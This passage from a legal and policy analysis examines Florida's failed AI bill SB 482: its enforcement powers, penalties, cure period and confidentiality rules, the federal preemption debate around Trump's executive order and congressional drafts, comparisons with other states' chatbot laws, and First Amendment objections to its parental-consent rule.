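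State law already addressed part of her concern. It forbids companies that run online school services from selling students' information or using it for targeted advertising. Her point about influence is harder to dismiss, because a privacy law doesn't prevent an AI tutor from giving a child bad advice.

Leek's main reply was that an opt-in could hurt students with disabilities and those learning English. This was weak because his own amendment exempted those two groups from the limits before grade 6, and he could have exempted them from an opt-in rule in the same way. A better argument for his side is that children whose parents ignore school forms may be the ones who most need free tutoring. That argument is strong for supervised lessons but less persuasive for software that a 12-year-old uses alone in the evening. A rule requiring consent only for unsupervised use would have met most of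 Grall's concern with little downside.

### Public contracts

A 2023 law already bars Florida's state and local governments from contracting with companies tied to seven "foreign countries of concern" if the contract would give the companies access to people's identifying information. The countries are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Venezuela and Syria. SB 482 would have extended the ban to all AI contracts, whether or not they involved personal information.

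From 1 July 2026, the bill would have barred public bodies from knowingly buying AI from a company that one of those governments owned or controlled, or that was organized or had its main place of business in one of those countries. The ban would have covered AI sold as "a portion or an option" of something else, such as accounting software with a built-in assistant. Before bidding, an officer or representative of the seller would have had to sign an affidavit, under penalty of perjury, that the company had none of these ties. A small town without the staff to investigate a supplier's ownership could have relied on that affidavit.

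This section came closer than any other part of the bill to fulfilling DeSantis's promise to keep government agencies from using DeepSeek. As a Chinese company, DeepSeek could not have truthfully signed the affidavit. But the affidavit covered the seller, not the origin of the software, so an American firm could have signed it truthfully and sold a Florida county a product built on one of DeepSeek's models, which others can download and run. An American subsidiary of a private Chinese company could have done the same, because the bill restricted sellers controlled by a foreign government but not those with private foreign owners. If the aim was to keep public data away from foreign governments, the subsidiary is the more serious omission, since a model running on an American firm's own computers may pose little danger.

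The rule on renewals was too broad. It would have barred public bodies from extending or renewing "a contract" with any company that had one of the listed ties, whether or not the contract was for AI. Read literally, it would have stopped a school district from renewing an agreement to buy desks from a manufacturer based in China. The analysts read the rule as covering only AI contracts, which is surely what Leek meant, but the wording stayed the same from the December filing to the March vote.

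## Enforcement and penalties

SB 482 would have let the Department of Legal Affairs investigate companies that broke its rules on companion chatbots, notices or personal data, give them time to fix the problem, and sue them for up to $50,000 per violation. The likeness rules relied mainly on private suits, and the section on AI tools in schools set no penalty.

### From complaint to subpoena

Under the text the Florida Senate passed, the department could investigate whenever a complaint or its own inquiries gave it "reason to believe" that a company was breaking the rules. It could take testimony under oath, collect evidence and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over material. For example, a mother who had approved her son's account with a companion app might complain that the app never alerted her when he wrote about hurting himself. The department would then want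 the boy's conversations and any record of whether the company's software had detected the message.

The company could ask a circuit court to narrow or cancel a subpoena within five business days or by the date set for compliance, whichever was later. A company with records outside Florida could make them available where they were, and the department could ask officials of that state to inspect them. A court could order witnesses to answer even if they feared incriminating themselves, but prosecutors could not use the answers against them, except in a perjury case.

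If a company refused to comply without a lawful excuse, the department could ask a court to compel it. The bill's own fine applied only to companies that tried to evade the investigation, such as by destroying documents or failing to appear in order to obstruct it. They could be fined up to $5,000 a week, plus attorney fees and costs. The fine would total at most $260,000 a year, which a large company with damaging transcripts might willingly pay. The court order was the stronger threat, because judges can punish people who defy one.

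FDUTPA already gives the state nearly identical powers (Florida Senate, *501.206 Investigative powers of enforcing authority*, 2024). The bill mainly added new duties whose violation the state could investigate and larger sums it could sue for.

### The 45-day cure period

After notifying a company in writing of an alleged violation, the department could give it 45 calendar days to fix the problem. Leek's original bill had no cure period. The Appropriations Committee added it in February, according to the Florida Senate's analysis of the committee's version.

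The department could choose whether to offer the 45 days, and could consider the number and frequency of the violations, the likelihood of injury to the public, and the safety of people or property. It could not offer the 45 days to a companion chatbot platform that had "willfully or knowingly disregarded" a user's age.

If the company fixed the problem to the department's satisfaction and sent proof, the department could not sue over it. The department could still issue a "letter of guidance" stating that the company would get no cure period for future violations, either after the fix or when it first granted the 45 days. A company that never received this letter might get another 45 days for a later violation. If a company missed the deadline, the department could sue.

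A cure period suits the notice rule because an airline could repair a broken pop-up in an afternoon, and few passengers would have suffered from its absence. It is a poor fit for the Tampa case, where repairing the alerts would not have made up for the company's failure to send the one the mother needed. The bill did not define a cure, so the department would have had to decide whether repairing the software was enough. It could have refused the 45 days because of the danger to the boy, and probably should have in such a case.

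### Penalties and standards of fault

The department would have sued under FDUTPA, the state's consumer law. According to the Florida Senate's April analysis, the remedies the state can already seek under that law include court orders to stop a practice, compensation on behalf of consumers, and penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. SB 482 would have raised the maximum to $50,000 for violations of its own rules.

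| Rules | Fault required | Who could sue | Maximum sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors' use of companion chatbots | Knowing or reckless | The department, or someone acting for a minor account holder | $50,000 per violation, plus punitive damages for a consistent pattern of knowing or reckless conduct; $10,000 for the minor |
| Bot notices | None | The department | $50,000 per violation |
| Personal data | None | The department | $50,000 per violation |

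Punitive damages are meant to punish a company rather than compensate a victim, and the bill set no amount for them.

The bill made it easier to be liable for minor violations than for serious ones. A bakery whose website stopped showing the notice after a software update would have broken the law even if nobody there knew. But a companion platform whose suicide alerts failed through ordinary carelessness would not have owed the $50,000 penalty, which required at least recklessness.

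FDUTPA's usual standard lies between the two. Under the Florida Senate's *501.2075 Civil penalty* (2023), a violation is willful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. A careless platform could therefore have had a better defense under the bill than under FDUTPA.

Requiring fault makes sense when a company mistakes a child for an adult, because it cannot seek a parent's consent for a child it does not know about. That reason does not apply to alerts, because by then a parent has consented and the company knows the user is a minor. The bill could have required fault only for mistakes about age.

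FDUTPA exempts banks and insurers in certain circumstances, but SB 482 would have removed the act's exemptions for suits over the bill's bot-notice and data rules. A bank that forgot to label its customer-service bot could have faced the same penalty as the bakery.

### What counts as one violation

The bill did not explain how to count violations. Suppose a faulty update causes a retailer's chatbot to hold 1,000 sessions without showing the opening notice. The retailer could owe up to $50,000 if the update counts as one violation, or up to $50 million if each session does. A court might also count by customer, which would make the maximum $20 million if 400 people held those sessions.

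Counting violations by session fits the text best, because the operator had to give the notice at the start of each "interaction". A judge could have imposed far less than the maximum, and the constitutional ban on excessive fines would have set some limit. But most companies would have wanted to settle long before a judge chose a figure, and the department could have bargained much harder with $50 million at stake than with $50,000.

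Other Florida laws avoid this problem. The penalty for price gouging is up to $1,000 per violation, with a limit of $25,000 in any 24 hours (Public.Law, *Fla. Stat. 501.164*). Another statute limits total fines to $10,000 for violations "of a similar nature", however often they occur (Public.Law, *Fla. Stat. 520.156*). SB 482 itself kept a rule from current law that counts each commercial transaction as one violation when a company uses a servicemember's likeness without consent.

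The Florida Bar's Business Law Section called Florida's penalties the highest of the three states it compared, citing $50,000 per violation against New York's $15,000 a day. Whether they are the highest depends on how violations are counted. A failure that lasted 100 days could cost a company up to $1.5 million in New York, but only $50,000 in Florida if a court treated it as one violation.

SB 482's maximum penalty of $50,000 matched that of Florida's 2024 social media law, which also allows punitive damages and suits by minors for up to $10,000. But the Legislature wrote the 2024 law for social media platforms, whereas SB 482 would have applied the penalty to any business with a bot on its website. The CCIA's objection to the bill's vague definitions matters most here, because a small business could have owed the penalty for honestly but wrongly concluding that its program was not a bot.

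The business lawyers also asked senators to delay the law until July 2027 so that companies could build the systems it required, but senators kept the 2026 date. If the House had passed SB 2-D at the end of April, companies would have had about two months to prepare. The cure period would have helped only those companies to which the department chose to grant it.

### Suits on behalf of minors

A minor account holder could recover up to $10,000, plus court costs and attorney fees, from a platform that knowingly or recklessly broke the rules on companion chatbots. The suit had to begin within one year of when the person suing knew, or reasonably should have known, of the alleged violation. The bill allowed suits only "on behalf of a minor account holder", so it was unclear whether a 17-year-old who turned 18 during that year could still sue.

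Grall's April complaint that the bill gave people no right to sue was therefore too broad, assuming the refiled text matched the original. But she was right about most people. Adults could not sue over a missing notice or the sale of their data, and parents could not use this section to recover their own losses.

The mother in Tampa could have sued for her son even if the department had accepted the company's repairs, which would have prevented only the department from suing. She would have had to prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. Ten thousand dollars is little compensation for a serious injury, but a lawyer might have taken the case because the bill provided for attorney fees. The bill also left other legal claims intact, so a family could still have brought a wrongful death suit like Garcia's.

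### Pointing to recognized standards

A company accused of a violation could try to show the department that it followed recognized practices. The bill named these as the "National Institute of Standards and Technology AI Risk Management Framework, ISO 42001", which combines the names of two separate documents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes the framework as voluntary guidance on managing AI risks. ISO 42001 is an international standard for how an organization manages its AI systems, and outside auditors can certify that a company meets it.

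The same wording appears in the chatbot, bot and data sections. It does not make clear whether a company had to follow both the NIST guidance and the ISO standard or could choose one. A small developer might be able to follow the NIST guidance, which is free, but not afford an ISO audit.

The evidence a company could use in its defense depended on the rule it was accused of breaking. A companion chatbot platform could use the standards only to defend its measures against sexual material harmful to minors. Its evidence could include conversation logs, the status of parental controls, and records of how it detected and responded to signs of harm. A bot operator could show that its labels and disclosures conformed to the standards. An AI company accused of mishandling data could show that it had checked its security and privacy controls against the standards.

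None of this guaranteed protection from a suit, because the department only had to accept the material "for the department's consideration". The drafting error would therefore probably have caused more confusion than harm. The bill was right to give such evidence no more weight than that, because both documents deal mostly with how an organization manages risk, and a company can have excellent procedures on paper while its chatbot sends sexual messages to a 13-year-old.

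### Whether the department had the staff

In February, the department asked for $987,062 to hire four more attorneys and two more financial investigators to screen complaints, investigate, write rules and handle lawsuits. By April, Florida Senate staff expected the department to have "sufficient existing resources". The refiled bill gave the department the same work, but the staff did not explain in their analysis what had changed.

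The February estimate is more convincing because it came from the office that would do the work and listed the tasks, though agencies have an obvious reason to ask for more staff than they need. The bill covered businesses of all sizes, from OpenAI to a bakery with a chat window, and left the department to fill many of its gaps by rule. Fines would not necessarily have paid for the extra staff, because civil penalties under FDUTPA go into the state's general revenue. Without more staff, the department would probably have pursued a few large companies and left most small ones alone.

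### Keeping investigations confidential

Florida's public records law lets anyone inspect most government documents. The Florida Senate's staff warned that the law would apply to any information the department gathered under SB 482, and that this could discourage people from sharing it and expose consumers to identity theft. A linked bill, SB 7030, would have kept these records confidential until an investigation ended or became inactive.

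Even afterward, some material would have stayed secret, including personal details, computer forensic reports, weaknesses in a company's data security, and "proprietary information". The Florida Senate's *CS for SB 7030* (2026) lists five features of proprietary information, such as that the company owns or controls it and that disclosure would hurt the company's competitive position. The text does not specify whether information must have all five features, and the staff analysis puts an "or" before the last. Requiring all five makes much more sense, because if one were enough, a company could have kept almost any internal document secret just by owning it.

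There is a strong case for keeping an investigation secret, since a company that learns what the department is looking for may hide it. But secrecy would also have disadvantaged families, because a platform could have spent its 45 days repairing a dangerous fault while parents knew nothing about it. The department could have released information to help notify the public or find victims, but only victims of "improper use or disposal of customer records", a phrase that fits a data leak better than a harmful conversation. It might have relied instead on its broader power to disclose information in the course of its official duties. The one-year deadline for a minor's suit would also have kept running while the department's evidence remained confidential.

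SB 7030 would have limited access to public records, so the state constitution required two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber to approve it. It would have taken effect only if SB 482 became law, and would have expired on 2 October 2031 unless the Legislature renewed it. The Senate passed it 34 to 3 on 4 March, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/SB 7030* (2026). The Florida Senate's *SB 4-D* (2026) records that the refiled version, SB 4-D, died on 29 April in the same House subcommittee as SB 2-D.

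In the same regular session, both chambers passed a bill extending until 2031 similar exemptions for investigations of social media platforms, according to the Florida Senate's *2026 Summary of Legislation Passed* (2026). The House accepted this kind of secrecy in that bill, so SB 7030 most likely failed because it had no purpose without SB 482.

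## Whether states or Congress should make the rules

Perez objected to SB 482 mainly because he thought the federal government should make the rules for AI, an objection that would have applied equally to a better-drafted bill. Driskell, the House Democratic leader, largely agreed, but her reason was the effect on innovation rather than loyalty to Trump.

### The case for one national rule

FlaglerLive, a local news site, quotes Perez's complaint that states had no federal mandate to "take the initiative" on AI. But states don't legally need one. They can regulate consumer products, contracts with minors and business conduct on their own authority unless the U.S. Constitution or a valid federal law prevents it.

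The argument is better as policy. A company offers the same chatbot to people in every state. If each state sets its own notice requirements, penalties and definition of a companion chatbot, the company has to study up to fifty laws, then build several versions or apply the strictest rule to everyone. Perez called this a "patchwork", the Miami Herald reports, and Driskell used the same word. Driskell had no party reason to defer to Trump, so the objection can't be dismissed as deference to him.

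Small companies would struggle most with the cost of following different rules in each state. OpenAI can pay lawyers to track fifty legislatures, while a start-up with six employees may have to guess what the rules require or stay out of some states. Complicated state rules can therefore protect the largest companies from smaller rivals, which is awkward for DeSantis because he accused the House of siding with "big tech".

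Perez also described technology as a national security issue. That is a reason for federal rules on some AI questions, such as which countries may buy advanced chips, but it has little bearing on whether a 14-year-old needs a parent's consent to use a companion app.

### The reply from DeSantis and Leek

The bill's supporters answered that no national rule existed. The Florida Senate's analysts noted in April that the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law. Leek had already said "God help you" to anyone planning to wait for Congress, and DeSantis argued that the state could not wait.

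In July 2025 the U.S. Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Without federal rules to replace those laws, the moratorium would have left chatbot companies with no AI rules to follow. DeSantis's charge about "big tech" is most persuasive on this point. If states may not act and Congress does not, the companies benefit, and parents get only the controls the companies choose to offer.

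Florida's own record also supported him. The Legislature passed the Digital Bill of Rights in 2023 and the social media law in 2024 without waiting for Congress, and the House approved both. Perez could reply that the social media law was still in court two years later, which is presumably part of what he meant when he said Florida had not managed to get "even old-school tech" right.

The argument from urgency shows that somebody should have acted, but not that every section of SB 482 belonged in state law. The bill had no clause ending the Florida law once Congress passed an equivalent. Such a clause would have met some of Perez's concern, because Florida would then have been filling a gap instead of competing with the federal government.

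### What Trump ordered

The federal policy to which Perez deferred was Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025. The text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes three complaints about state laws: they create "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", some of them force developers to build ideological bias into their systems, and some reach beyond the state's own borders. Trump called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Until one existed, he wanted federal officials to put pressure on the states in several ways:

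- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws.
- The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a review identifying "onerous" state laws and any that the task force should look at.
- The secretary also had 90 days to issue a notice making states with onerous laws ineligible for certain broadband money, as far as federal law allowed.
- Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to grants over which they had discretion.
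- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer law, had 90 days to explain when that law overrides state rules requiring AI models to alter "truthful outputs".

The grant conditions could apply to states that had already passed AI laws. Such a state could still get the money if it signed a binding agreement not to enforce its law while the grant lasted. If Florida had passed SB 482 and an agency had judged that it conflicted with the order, the state might have had to choose between receiving a grant and enforcing the law.

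The order's exception for child safety is in a separate section, in which Trump told two White House advisers to draft legislation for Congress that would override conflicting state laws. He barred them from proposing to override "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety, state governments' own purchase and use of AI, or most aspects of data centers and computing infrastructure.

This exception limits only the legislation the advisers were to draft. It does not apply to the task force, the commerce secretary's review or the conditions on money. *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), by the law firm ZwillGen, therefore overstates the exception when it describes child safety protections as "explicitly carved out from federal preemption efforts". Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Another firm, Morrison Foerster (2025), thought it unclear whether the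 commerce secretary would list the companion chatbot laws in California and New York as onerous.

Both sides in Florida could therefore find support in the order, but DeSantis had the better reading. Perez argued that the president wanted a single national rule, but on child safety the president had told his advisers to leave state laws in place. Perez could still point out that the federal government remained free to sue over a child-safety law or withhold money because of one.

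### Which parts of SB 482 the exceptions fit

The child-safety exception closely fits the companion chatbot rules. Parental consent, the five parental controls, the break reminders and the duty to prevent sexual material were all meant to protect minors. The exception probably also fits the limits on AI teaching tools before grade 6 and the parents' right to opt out.

The ban on buying AI from suppliers with ties to China and the other listed countries falls under the order's exception for government purchasing, at least when a state agency is the buyer. It is less clear whether the exception covers purchases by cities and school districts, because the order refers to "State government procurement".

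The remaining sections would have had little protection. An airline's hourly notice to a 50-year-old passenger, a florist's customer list and an AI-made video of a newsreader selling trucks have nothing to do with child safety. Supporters could argue that a notice sent to everyone would also reach children who had lied about their age, and that the data section also protected children's information, but almost any consumer law protects some children, so that reading would leave the child-safety exception without a limit. Trump's advisers could also have added "other topics" to the list, but nobody could count on that.

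A bill with only the rules for minors and state contracts would have fit almost entirely within the exceptions. Perez's deference to Trump is therefore a fair reason to object to the notice, data and likeness sections, but not a good reason to refuse to hear the rest of the bill.

### Why the order could not override Florida law

The Supremacy Clause makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties superior to state law, but it does not list executive orders. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the officials who work for him, and it can displace a state law only if the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president that power. Congress sometimes lets a federal agency write regulations that override state law, but it had passed no statute giving the president control over state rules for chatbots. As ZwillGen notes, state AI laws remain enforceable unless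 a court blocks them or Congress overrides them. DeSantis was right in December that an order could not override a state legislature.

The task force would have had to persuade a judge that a state law was unlawful. The order suggests arguing that the law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is unlawful for some other reason.

A challenge to SB 482 based on the commerce argument would have been hard to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on how farmers raise pigs for pork sold in the state, even though most of that pork came from elsewhere. The challengers did not claim that the law favored California farmers, and the Court refused to strike it down merely because it affected farms in other states. SB 482 likewise did not distinguish between Florida companies and others, and its chatbot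 and notice rules protected only Florida residents.

The second argument had little basis because no federal regulation set rules for companion chatbots. The FTC's planned statement would not have strengthened it much either, because a notice that a chatbot is not human doesn't make its answers less truthful. The First Amendment, which falls into the third category, posed a more serious threat to the bill.

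The threat to broadband money also depended on Congress, which had created and funded the program. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees it, wrote to the agency in charge on 10 March. According to Community Networks' *BEAD ‘Non-Deployment’ Fund Guidance A No Show, Creating More Delays*, he warned that executive orders "do not supersede federal law" and gave the agency no power to withhold billions that Congress had appropriated. He was probably right, but a legally weak threat can still work if enough money is at stake. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) put the sum at $21 billion nationwide, and a state that won in court might still have waited years for its share.

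### What the administration did with the order

The attorney general created the task force on time, in a Justice Department memo of 9 January, but the rest of the program fell behind. The commerce secretary's review, the FTC's statement and the broadband notice were all due on 11 March, but none had appeared by 24 April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). The broadband agency said it needed more time to read comments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators on 22 April that the guidance would be ready within two months, but Community Networks' *Lawmakers Press Trump Admin To Stop Waffling On BEAD ‘Non Deployment Funds’* (2026) found it still missing in late June.

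Four days before the House turned away SB 2-D, the administration had not published a list of onerous state laws or a rule for taking money from the states that had them. The loss of federal funds that some Florida legislators feared was still only a possibility.

The government made its first move in court that same day, when the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado. The suit challenged a 2024 law on how businesses use AI in decisions about jobs, housing, credit and insurance. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes that it was the only state law Trump's order had singled out. The case soon paused after xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general asked the judge to suspend its deadlines because state legislators might replace the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused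 as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*.

Colorado's legislators replaced the original law with SB 189, a narrower law that relies mainly on notices to consumers. Federal pressure may have contributed, although Colorado had already postponed the original law once. In *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*, the law firm McDermott expects xAI and the department to challenge the replacement as well.

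xAI also sued Minnesota on 27 July, this time without the federal government. It wanted to block a new ban on AI "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs of people into realistic nude ones, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. A federal judge refused on 4 September, mainly because the company had waited about three months after the law passed and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, and xAI appealed (AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). Neither case involved a companion chatbot law, and neither had settled how far states may go in regulating AI.

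State legislatures had so little litigation to fear that informal pressure may have mattered more. The White House could send its letter against the Utah bill without going to court or publishing a list, and the bill died.

### What Congress did in 2026

On 20 March the White House issued a National Policy Framework for AI, which the Florida Senate's analysts describe as recommendations to Congress for a minimally burdensome national system. The framework had no legal force, so when the House rejected SB 2-D five weeks later, the federal policy that Perez wanted Florida to follow consisted of an order to officials and a set of proposals.

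Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first detailed bipartisan plan on 4 June, after the Florida sessions were over. Their draft bill would require large AI developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. In return, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

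Most of SB 482 would probably have survived that draft. The bill regulated accounts, notices, data and school software, which concern how companies offer AI to the public rather than how they build models. The most likely exception is the duty to keep companion chatbots from producing sexual material for minors. A company could have argued that this duty regulated development, because meeting it might involve training the model differently. That argument would have been weak, since the company could also have met the duty by filtering the chatbot's replies.

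The line in the June draft is sensible. A company trains a model once for the whole country, so fifty sets of rules on training would be hard to follow, and one state could end up deciding for the rest. Parental consent applies to one child's account at a time, and states have long made most of the law on families and contracts with minors.

In September, Senate negotiators had a more ambitious draft. It would give AI companies a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm) and let the federal government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. If the override covered chatbot laws, a Florida statute might have lasted only a year or so, but Floridians would have gained a federal duty of care in exchange rather than being left with no rules. State laws may make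 such a bargain more likely, since they give companies a reason to accept federal rules they would otherwise oppose.

Congress also had bills on children and chatbots. The Florida Bar's business lawyers had recommended that SB 482 use the wording on age checks from one of them, the GUARD Act, which would forbid companies to offer AI companions to minors at all. A federal law on this subject could therefore have been stricter than Florida's, so people could support national rules without wanting weak ones.

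None of this produced a comprehensive law. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. Two days later, McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were growing more willing to regulate, but that the process might not be quick. Some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). By 28 September, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the November elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

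Democrats then won both chambers of Congress, and they take control in January 2027. Smith (2026) argues in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the result leaves the differing state laws in place for now but could lead to a federal standard. Trump can still veto such a standard. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects the veto to push Congress toward lighter rules. The veto could just as easily lead to another year without a law if Democrats refuse to pass anything Trump would sign.

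When Perez rejected the bill in April, he said he expected Congress to act soon. By early December, Congress still had not passed a comprehensive AI law. Leek's forecast was more accurate, and it was also the more likely one at the time.

### Whether the state laws conflict

The Associated Press's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after Trump warned them not to. Protecting minors was a large part of this activity, according to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026).

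Perez's "50 different proposals" would be a serious problem if the laws contradicted one another. The table compares SB 482 with six state laws, five on chatbots or AI notices and one on image tools.

| Law | What it covers | Notice about AI | Other main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida SB 482 (failed) | Nearly all public bots, with stricter rules for minors using companion chatbots | At the start and every hour for everyone; break reminders for minors on the same schedule | Parental consent and controls; alerts to parents; measures against sexual material |
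| California SB 243 (2025) | Companion chatbots | Minors must learn that they are using AI and get a break reminder every three hours | Suicide-prevention protocol; crisis referrals; measures against sexual material |
| New York (2025) | AI companions | At the start and every three hours, for everyone | Protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts; crisis referrals |
| Utah (2025) | Mental health chatbots | Before first use, after a week away, and whenever the user asks | Limits on selling or sharing users' health information |
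| Maine (2025) | Chatbots in trade and commerce | If a reasonable consumer could mistake the chatbot for a human | None |
| Colorado SB 189 (2026) | AI systems, replacing the 2024 law on decisions such as hiring and lending | Notices to consumers | Disclosure of adverse outcomes; human review |
| Minnesota HF 1606 (2026) | AI nudification tools | None | Ban on the technology |

The laws differ, but none of them forbids what another requires. A company running one companion app across the country could tell every user, at the start and every hour, "You are talking with an AI, not a human." That would meet Florida's schedule and therefore New York's, which is looser. Also suggesting that users under 18 take a break would satisfy California as well as Florida. If the app also answered truthfully whenever asked whether it was human, it would meet the most distinctive part of Utah's notice rule.

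The company would then need a protocol for conversations about suicide, which California requires it to publish on its website. Florida's bill did not require one but would have allowed it. California also requires a warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, which the company could put on its sign-up page in every state. For Florida's minors, it would have to add parental consent, the five controls and the alerts. None of the other laws in the table would prevent it from offering those.

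A company could have followed both SB 482's data section, which barred AI companies from disclosing identifiable information about users, and the California and New York laws that require referrals to crisis services. A referral means giving the user a telephone number or a link, so the company doesn't have to give the crisis service the user's name.

Legislators also copy one another, which reduces the differences between state laws. Leek's original definition of a companion chatbot followed California's almost word for word. The Appropriations Committee's replacement, which tests for memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue, closely resembles New York's. Florida's exclusions for customer service, video games and smart speakers are close to those in California's law.

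Small differences in wording can still matter. New York's definition covers systems "designed to" simulate a sustained human-like relationship, while Florida's would have covered any system "capable of" the three behaviors. ChatGPT could plausibly fall outside New York's law and inside Florida's. OpenAI would then have had to decide whether to ask Florida parents for consent to a product that needed no companion notices in New York. That is a real burden, but OpenAI could resolve it with a lawyer's judgment, without building a second chatbot.

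Florida's residency test would have caused more trouble. A company can estimate which state a user is in from the internet connection, but it cannot easily tell whether the user has lived in Florida for more than six of the past twelve months. Many companies would have treated everyone in the state as a resident because that is simpler, and tourists would have seen a few unnecessary pop-ups. Senators could have avoided the problem by covering anyone who used the service in Florida.

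### The spillover from the strictest state

Driskell and Perez would have had a stronger argument if they had focused less on conflicting rules and more on how one state's rules can affect people in other states. A company that wants one product for the whole country will often follow the strictest rule everywhere. The hourly notice that Florida's Senate chose could then appear in Ohio, whose voters had no say in it. If researchers later found that frequent reminders harm isolated users, Florida's mistake would have affected users across the country.

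The risk is greatest for features such as notices, which companies can show to everyone at little expense. It is much smaller for parental consent. A company that asked every American parent for permission would lose young users in states that don't require it, so it would have good reason to limit the consent screen to Florida. Parental consent, the part of SB 482 that mattered most to children, was therefore the part least likely to spread to other states.

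Spillover also has benefits. If California requires a suicide-prevention protocol and a company adopts it for all users, a teenager in Tampa gets some protection too. Other states' laws may already provide some of the protection that SB 482 was meant to provide, although they do not give Florida parents the consent rights, controls or alerts in the bill.

### Costs and early enforcement

There is little evidence on how much compliance costs. The total number of state AI laws is a poor measure of that cost because any one company may have to follow only some of them. Minnesota's nudification ban and Colorado's rules on hiring and lending would both add to the total, but a company whose companion app neither edits photographs nor screens job applicants could largely ignore them.

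The federal order was meant to spare companies a patchwork of state laws, but for a while it made planning for those laws harder. S&P Global's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026) shows that companies did not know in March which state laws the administration would challenge, so they could not tell whether to spend money complying with them.

In the remarks that reporters quoted, neither Perez nor Driskell gave a figure for the cost or named a product that a state chatbot law had kept off the market. Their prediction could still come true as more states pass laws, but the expense of complying with the companion chatbot laws in the table looks modest for a large company, which would need some warning screens, a crisis protocol, and legal advice about who is covered. SB 482's parental controls would have cost more to build, and its data rules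 might have cost even more because they would have applied to businesses that had nothing to do with companion chatbots.

Character Technologies, whose product was at the center of the Setzer case, was in bankruptcy by October. Wisconsin joined a coalition of state attorneys general in asking for protections for children and other consumers in any sale of the business, according to WisBusiness' *Dept. of Justice* (2026). The company had other reasons to be in trouble, since it had settled five family lawsuits in January and had banned minors from open-ended chats, so its bankruptcy should not be treated as evidence that state rules ruin companies.

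The most prominent state enforcement of 2026 relied on laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices rather than on chatbot laws. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they filed separately but worked together, with the same outside lawyers and long identical passages in their complaints. All eight claimed that OpenAI broke their states' trade practices laws by marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

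These suits weaken the case for stopping states from passing chatbot laws. Laws on deceptive practices apply to all businesses, and a federal ban on only state AI laws might not affect them. Courts in eight states could then each decide, after the fact, what a general consumer law required of OpenAI's chatbot. Under a statute like SB 482, though it was loosely drafted, the company would at least have known in advance that it had to get a parent's consent and send an alert when a child wrote about suicide.

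## Free-speech objections

Companies could have challenged SB 482 under the First Amendment even if Trump's order and Congress had left it alone. The bill would have barred minors from talking with companion chatbots without a parent's consent and required companies to display messages chosen by the state. The First Amendment protects the right to speak, to listen, and to stay silent. Martinez counted compelled speech among the issues the bill left unresolved.

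Judges in these cases first ask whether a law affects speech. If it does, they ask whether it is "content based", meaning that it singles out speech for its topic or message. Content-based laws face strict scrutiny, which few survive. The court presumes the law unconstitutional, and the state must prove that it has a compelling reason for the law and has drawn it narrowly to serve that reason. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, under which it must serve an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden much more speech than that purpose needs. A town's ban on loudspeakers in a park after 10 p.m. would face intermediate scrutiny, but it would face strict scrutiny if it applied only to speeches about war.

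### The case against requiring consent

The strongest precedent against the consent rule is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling or renting violent video games to minors. California argued that the law helped parents, who could still buy the games for their children. Justice Antonin Scalia replied that a state might be able to make concert promoters turn away children whose parents had forbidden them to go, but that this would not give it the power to stop children from hearing or saying anything without their parents' prior consent. SB 482 required that kind of consent, so a child whose parent never answered could not have an account. A rule that closed accounts only when a parent objected would have been much easier to defend.

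The Court applied strict scrutiny in *Brown* because California had singled out violent content. It found the state's evidence too weak, since the studies showed a correlation between violent games and aggression but did not prove that the games caused it. Florida's evidence on companion chatbots came mostly from individual cases and did not prove causation either, so the consent rule would probably have failed strict scrutiny.

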